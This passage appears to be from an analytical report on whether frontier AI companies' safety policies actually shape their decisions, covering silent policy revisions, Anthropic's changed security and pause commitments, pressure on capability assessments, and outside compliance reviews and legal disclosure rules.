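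The holds that become public are probably unrepresentative too. An incident that harms another organisation is hard to keep secret, and the company will want to explain what it did in response. This makes incidents look like a more common cause of holds than they are. Anthropic's account of its April freeze, for example, appeared in a post it wrote because of the summer's incidents. If a company held a model back because of a threshold, with no incident and no announced launch date, it might never disclose the hold.

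Disputed launches have the opposite bias. They tend to become public when unhappy employees talk to reporters or a watchdog compares a launch with the policy, so a launch that everyone considered properly tested is unlikely to make the news. Adding a few disputed launches to a list of holds makes the list less one-sided, but the list still doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often the policy matters.

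### The cases compared

Strong evidence that a policy influenced a decision would have to include internal records of what the company planned to do before anyone applied the policy. No such records are public for any of these cases.

| Case | Did the text require a hold or safeguard? | When did the company publicly cite the policy? | Main rival causes | Who is the source? | Case for influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
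| GPT-6 Astra: paused work, stricter controls, restricted access | Yes for extra safeguards; possibly a fuller halt | As it announced the action | Alarming test results, the July incident, the law | The company | Moderate for safeguards; weak for the release date |
| OpenAI's summer training pauses | Unclear for the two-week pause; possibly for the largest run | Afterwards, alongside the incident | The July incident | The company | Weak; slightly better for the largest run |
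| OpenAI's September training pause | Possibly, if the model was Critical | Not as the stated reason | The breach in training | The company, through the press; outside evaluators on some security flaws | Weak |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: release shelved | Unclear, because the company named no threshold | It cited a "bar" and its "safety standards" | The September breach, scrutiny, product quality | A company official and press reports | Weak for the framework; moderate for some internal standard |
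| Anthropic's summer training pause | No | Only as a place for more detail | Its own incidents, and OpenAI's disclosure | The company | Weak |
| GPT-4o: testing compressed, launch on time | Tests, but apparently no minimum time | Unclear | A fixed launch date | Anonymous staff, with the company's reply | Possible for the tests; none visible for the date |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: launch went ahead | Disputed | At launch, with a narrower reading | Pressure to launch; sincere disagreement about the text | A watchdog group, with the company's reply | Unclear |

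## What can outsiders check when the policy and the risk assessment can also change?

A company can fully comply with its safety policy and still release the model it already planned to release. If the policy would block the launch, the company can revise the policy first. If a test result would trigger a requirement, the people who interpret the result can decide that the model falls just short of the threshold. In both cases, an auditor who compares the launch with the current policy and the official finding will see full compliance. Outsiders can check policy revisions fairly well because developers publish their policies, but risk assessments are much harder to check because companies keep most of the underlying evidence private.

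### How much developers disclose about revisions

In September 2026 Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much readers can learn about a policy revision from the developer's account of it, such as a changelog or an announcement. *Silent Revision* compares twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and covers 710 commitments, meaning statements that the company will or may do something. A change counts as material if it alters, for example, what triggers a commitment, how firm it is or what must follow from a test result.

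Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes. The other four were all from xAI, which published no accounts. The eight pairs contain 392 material changes.

| What a reader of the developer's account would learn | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only which commitment, or group of commitments, changed | 134 | 34% |
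| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The bottom two rows both count as silent on a strict standard, which gives 64%, but only the last row does on a lenient one. Microsoft's 2026 revision includes a typical change from the middle row. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and the revision changed this to at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft mentions "adjusting" the schedule but not that the discussions may become less frequent.

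Across all twelve pairs, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to about 48%. The 75% figure also counts changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Without these mixed cases, the share for existing commitments is 70%. The companies were therefore loosening many existing commitments while adding new ones, which is less alarming than the 75% figure alone would suggest.

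On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the rates were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers seem to mention weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but more vaguely.

The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model did the first pass, Zhu settled the doubtful cases, and no other person coded independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample, but when rating how fully the developer had announced a change, they agreed with the final codes less than researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. Re-examining disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. Counting changes by section of the document instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. Anthropic's models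 also coded Anthropic's own revisions, which account for 165 of the 392 changes.

The most complete account a developer can give of a revision is a redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions but didn't for version 3.0, its largest. According to Zhu, 58 of that version's 86 material changes were unannounced under the strict standard. One of the 58 removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2, the only item on that list was help with sophisticated cyberattacks.

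### The security change of May 2025

Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The revision, Version 2.2, changed a footnote about insiders, the employees who might steal a model's weights, so that the standard excluded many more people. Anthropic would previously protect against "most insider risk" under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force since 31 March, which excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

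| Possible thief | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to the systems that process the weights, and no way to request it | Covered | Covered |
| An employee who has access or can request it temporarily | Apparently covered | Excluded |
| An employee compromised by a state, but not highly sophisticated | Apparently covered | Excluded |
| A highly sophisticated employee compromised by a state | Excluded | Excluded |

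Anthropic called the employees in the second row "sophisticated", but the new footnote defined the term by access rather than skill. An ordinary engineer who could request an hour of access to the right system fell outside the standard, even though such employees have the best opportunity to take the weights.

Anthropic published a redline and a changelog entry for this revision, and described the change as minor on its policy page. In the changelog, it argued that the dangers behind the ASL-3 biology threshold didn't warrant protection against either excluded group, because those dangers involve large numbers of people with unguarded access. The argument looks stronger for a spy who would keep a stolen model secret than for an angry employee who would post it online.

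The company might have lowered the standard because it couldn't meet the old one by the launch. The timing suggests this, as does Karnofsky's view that protecting the weights from sophisticated employees was unrealistic in the time available. This explanation is compatible with the published reason, but the two would leave different records. A reassessment of the threat should have produced an analysis of what an insider might do with the weights. If the deadline prompted the change, the first draft of the change should follow a status report on unfinished controls.

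Even if the developer would have missed the old standard, it might still have launched on time. Both versions of the policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. An investigator would have to establish whether any such measure was practical before concluding that the revision prevented a delay.

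A revision just before a launch is also some evidence that the policy mattered to the people involved, because a company that ignored its policy would have no need to edit it. Someone at Anthropic presumably compared the text with what the company was about to do and thought a mismatch was worth fixing. The policy may therefore have prompted months of security work before the company weakened the one requirement it couldn't or didn't want to meet.

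### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in stages.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | It would pause training of a model that needed the ASL-3 security standard until that standard was in place; if no interim measure could control the risk, it would withdraw a released model or delete the weights |
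| 3.0 (February 2026) | While it had a significant lead over competitors with a highly capable model and lacked a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained |

Anthropic first loosened the general pledge in October 2024, when version 2.0 replaced it with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic did announce the February 2026 change at length.

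Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies on the argument that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The previous version already included an exception for it. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and invested significantly in persuading the US government to act. Because the policy was rewritten, Anthropic did not need to use that exception.

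Karnofsky's reasons were more practical. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers, which he believed the company couldn't achieve in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and thought unilateral commitments had never been a good idea.

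Some critics saw the rewrite as a signal to other companies that they could drop their promises too. Others worried that regulators would stop taking such policies seriously. Karnofsky replied that a principled revision sends a better signal than a last-minute one, and that regulators would be right to conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies. One reader told him that the weakened commitments were expected, but that his apparent reluctance to take responsibility for getting governments to act was disappointing.

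Karnofsky also wrote that he doesn't believe any leading AI company would stop or significantly slow development on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, removing the pledge didn't prevent a long pause, because Anthropic would have continued anyway. His prediction favours the rewrite he led, and it is now very hard to test because Anthropic dropped the pledge before declaring that any model had crossed the next thresholds.

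### Telling learning from convenience

Many revisions are probably honest attempts to fix rules that didn't work. After finishing a round of evaluations three days late in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The reason is sensible and the delay was trivial, but the same timing would have complied with the new rule. The company reported four shortfalls from its first year under the policy and dealt with three of them at least partly by changing or clarifying the text. An outsider who tracked compliance from year to year could therefore see an improvement even if staff worked exactly as before.

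Dated versions of the policy help to separate changes in decisions from changes in the policy. The analyst scores each decision against the version in force that day, then against the version in force at the start of the period. Suppose an invented company makes 40 in-scope decisions in a year, and 38 comply with the version in force at the time, but only 30 of those would have complied with the January version. The company can truthfully report 95% compliance, although eight of the compliant decisions complied only because the policy had been revised.

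She then finds out when someone first proposed each revision. If five of the eight rest on changes that staff drafted before the decision came up, those changes look like ordinary maintenance. The other three rest on changes drafted after a team realised that its plan would break the old rule, so they need a closer look.

| Evidence | Fits honest learning | Fits a convenient revision |
|---|---|---|
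| First draft | Written before anyone knew which launch it would affect | Written after the test results or the promised launch date |
| Stated reason | New evidence about the risk, or a rule that produced bad tests | The work won't be finished in time |
| What changed | The whole rule, including parts that became stricter | Only the clause that stood in the way |
| Later behaviour | The company keeps the new rule when it becomes inconvenient | The company changes it again |

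None of these is decisive, because companies often discover that a rule is bad only when they first have to apply it, and an honest correction can easily come at a suspicious moment. It helps to ask whether the company would also have corrected the rule if doing so had made it stricter and delayed the launch.

Outsiders can do the scoring with public versions, but they need internal drafts or board papers to find out when changes were proposed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, so the board's papers are a good place to look. Outsiders should also keep their own copies of each policy. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. *Silent Revision* records that the edit deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covered,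 so a model that only equalled the best existing ones was no longer covered.

### Pressure on the risk assessment

The policy can also influence a finding about a model's capabilities. Karnofsky felt pressure to find models below the thresholds because, under the old text, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. That could have been extremely damaging to the company and, he thought, of little benefit to the public. He felt similar pressure to conclude that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

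His view that the company made no unreasonable calls deserves some weight because he saw the work closely, but people under pressure often can't tell how much it has influenced them. A dozen judgements can each be defensible and still all lean the same way. If the company's judgements did, the policy would have changed the assessment instead of the launch, and in the opposite direction from the one intended.

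Anthropic's rule of treating a model as over a threshold unless the company could show otherwise was supposed to guard against this. The rule worked roughly as written for Claude Opus 4 and the biology threshold. Karnofsky wrote nine months later that, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. In that case uncertainty led to more caution, but the protections were ready by then and caution required fairly little sacrifice. The pressure he describes concerned thresholds where the same uncertainty could have meant a pause. An analyst could compare borderline decisions where protections were ready with those where caution could have meant a pause, and would have reason for concern if the company resolved doubts cautiously only when that required little sacrifice.

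On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic made a borderline determination that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. The company admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required. A developer can reduce the pressure on such a determination by taking the precaution whatever it finds, provided that the precaution is practical.

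Vague thresholds leave more room for this kind of pressure. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold partly as AI progress accelerating substantially from 2020–2024 rates, and gave doubling as an example. The September 2025 version of the policy says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though the announcement said the definitions had been sharpened. Without a number, assessors can disagree about how much acceleration counts as substantial, as well as about how much has occurred.

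A company could test for shading by having people assess the evidence without knowing what depends on their answer. The assessors would see the test results but not the model's name, the launch date or the threshold. They would estimate what the model can do, such as how much it would help a novice with a particular task, and someone else would compare their estimates with the threshold. Experienced staff may already know the thresholds, so at least some assessors should come from outside the company.

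Suppose a blind panel assesses 12 past models and puts five above the threshold, while the company had put only two of those five above it. All three disagreements point toward shading, but with so few cases that could easily be chance. If disagreements were equally likely in either direction, three out of three would fall on the same side a quarter of the time:

2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

Six out of six would happen only about 3% of the time. Numerical estimates from several assessors would show a lean in one direction sooner than yes-or-no findings would.

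The panel would still depend on tests that the company chose and ran. Some of Anthropic's 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though Anthropic considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. If test results understate what a model can do, blind assessors will understate it too, even if they are honest. An outside team should repeat a few of the tests, with the same access to the model and enough time to try harder to draw out its abilities.

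Under Version 3.0, a worrying conclusion in a Risk Report no longer forces the company to pause, and Karnofsky expects people to be more honest in the reports as a result. That seems plausible, but a finding is also less likely to change a decision if it doesn't require any action. Blind assessment could reduce the pressure to avoid worrying conclusions while keeping the requirement to pause.

### What an outside review can establish

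*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent body could check whether a developer follows its own policy, which is separate from reviewing whether the policy is adequate to control the risk. Neither kind of review covers the policy's influence on decisions, but a compliance reviewer would have access to many of the records needed to study it. The table lists the four kinds of information described in the paper and adds what each could contribute to measuring influence.

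| Information | Examples | Use in a compliance review | What to add for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, public statements | Who should approve a launch | Who approved launches before the policy existed |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | Whether the required report exists | Earlier drafts, showing what the team first proposed |
| Operational | Staff interviews, outside inquiries | Whether people follow the procedure | Which options they rejected, and why |
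| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | Whether the filters were running | When work on the filters began, and who asked for it |

The reviewer could apply the policy's text directly, translate it into a list of specific controls and check each one, or translate it into processes and rate how mature they are. For a policy that requires working filters before release, a control might be that the release tool refuses any model without a signed filter test. Checking specific controls makes the result depend less on one reviewer's reading of the policy. But if the company helps write the list and chooses controls it already passes, the list can hide a weak interpretation of the policy.

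Ambiguous rules are a particular problem. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide how to interpret unintended ambiguities, and the company would aim to clarify them in the next update. A reviewer who accepts their interpretation will rarely find a breach of an unclear rule. She should at least record when they adopted it, since an interpretation adopted during a delayed launch deserves less trust than one adopted six months earlier.

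Reviews may also change what they measure. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. They also suggest that a company could delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. These are good reasons to have a review, but a company that delays a launch because of a review might not have delayed it because of the policy alone. An influence study should record which delays began after the review started.

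They also list self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles. It would harm a study of influence more than an ordinary compliance review. A guarded employee will still file the required report, but she may stop writing messages like "can we ship without the filters?", which are the best evidence of what the company would otherwise have done. Reviewers can partly avoid this by using records from before the company announced the review. But employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Private interviews would encourage such disclosures, as would anonymous surveys like those the EU's Code of Practice suggests.

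Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest supervised reading rooms and a log of every file a reviewer opens. Measuring influence would make these precautions more important, because drafts and private messages can be more sensitive than organisation charts. A sample of perhaps 20 decisions, chosen by the reviewer, would expose much less than full access.

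A very light review might examine only structural information, and the company might disclose only that the review took place. Homewood and colleagues list both as minimalist options. An outsider would learn almost nothing from that disclosure, even about compliance.

By mid-2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. The entries up to 26 May 2026 in Anthropic's public log of policy updates include its own October 2024 review but no result from an outside compliance review. The clause in version 2.2 of its policy that committed Anthropic to such reviews didn't commit it to publishing them.

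Anthropic has also been moving toward outside review of its Risk Reports, which would be more likely than a check on procedure to catch a slanted assessment. In February 2026 Karnofsky described a pilot that covered one of the company's four areas of risk. He said suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have social ties to AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer, which gives management less control over who checks its work.

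### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. *Silent Revision* describes the Act as requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and, within thirty days of a material change, to publish the new version with a justification. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, released in July 2025, must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must also give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

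Neither set of rules requires a list of every commitment that changed. Zhu proposes requiring one that includes the direction of each change. A redline would provide most of that information. The existing duties have had no visible effect on disclosure so far. The strict rate of silent changes was 60% in the three revisions completed before the California law took effect and 67% in the five completed after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

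In a separate compliance framework, Anthropic also promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update. The changelog describes four versions from December 2025 to July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier texts were no longer available on the site that hosts the framework. Readers therefore couldn't check the company's account of what it had changed.

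The thirty-day limit also seems to let a company revise a rule on Monday, launch a model on Tuesday and publish the new text weeks later. Anthropic set a stricter rule in version 2.2, promising to update the public policy before any change took effect. That still allowed a revision eight days before a launch. To remove the suspicion, a company could apply each loosened requirement only to models whose testing begins after it publishes the change.
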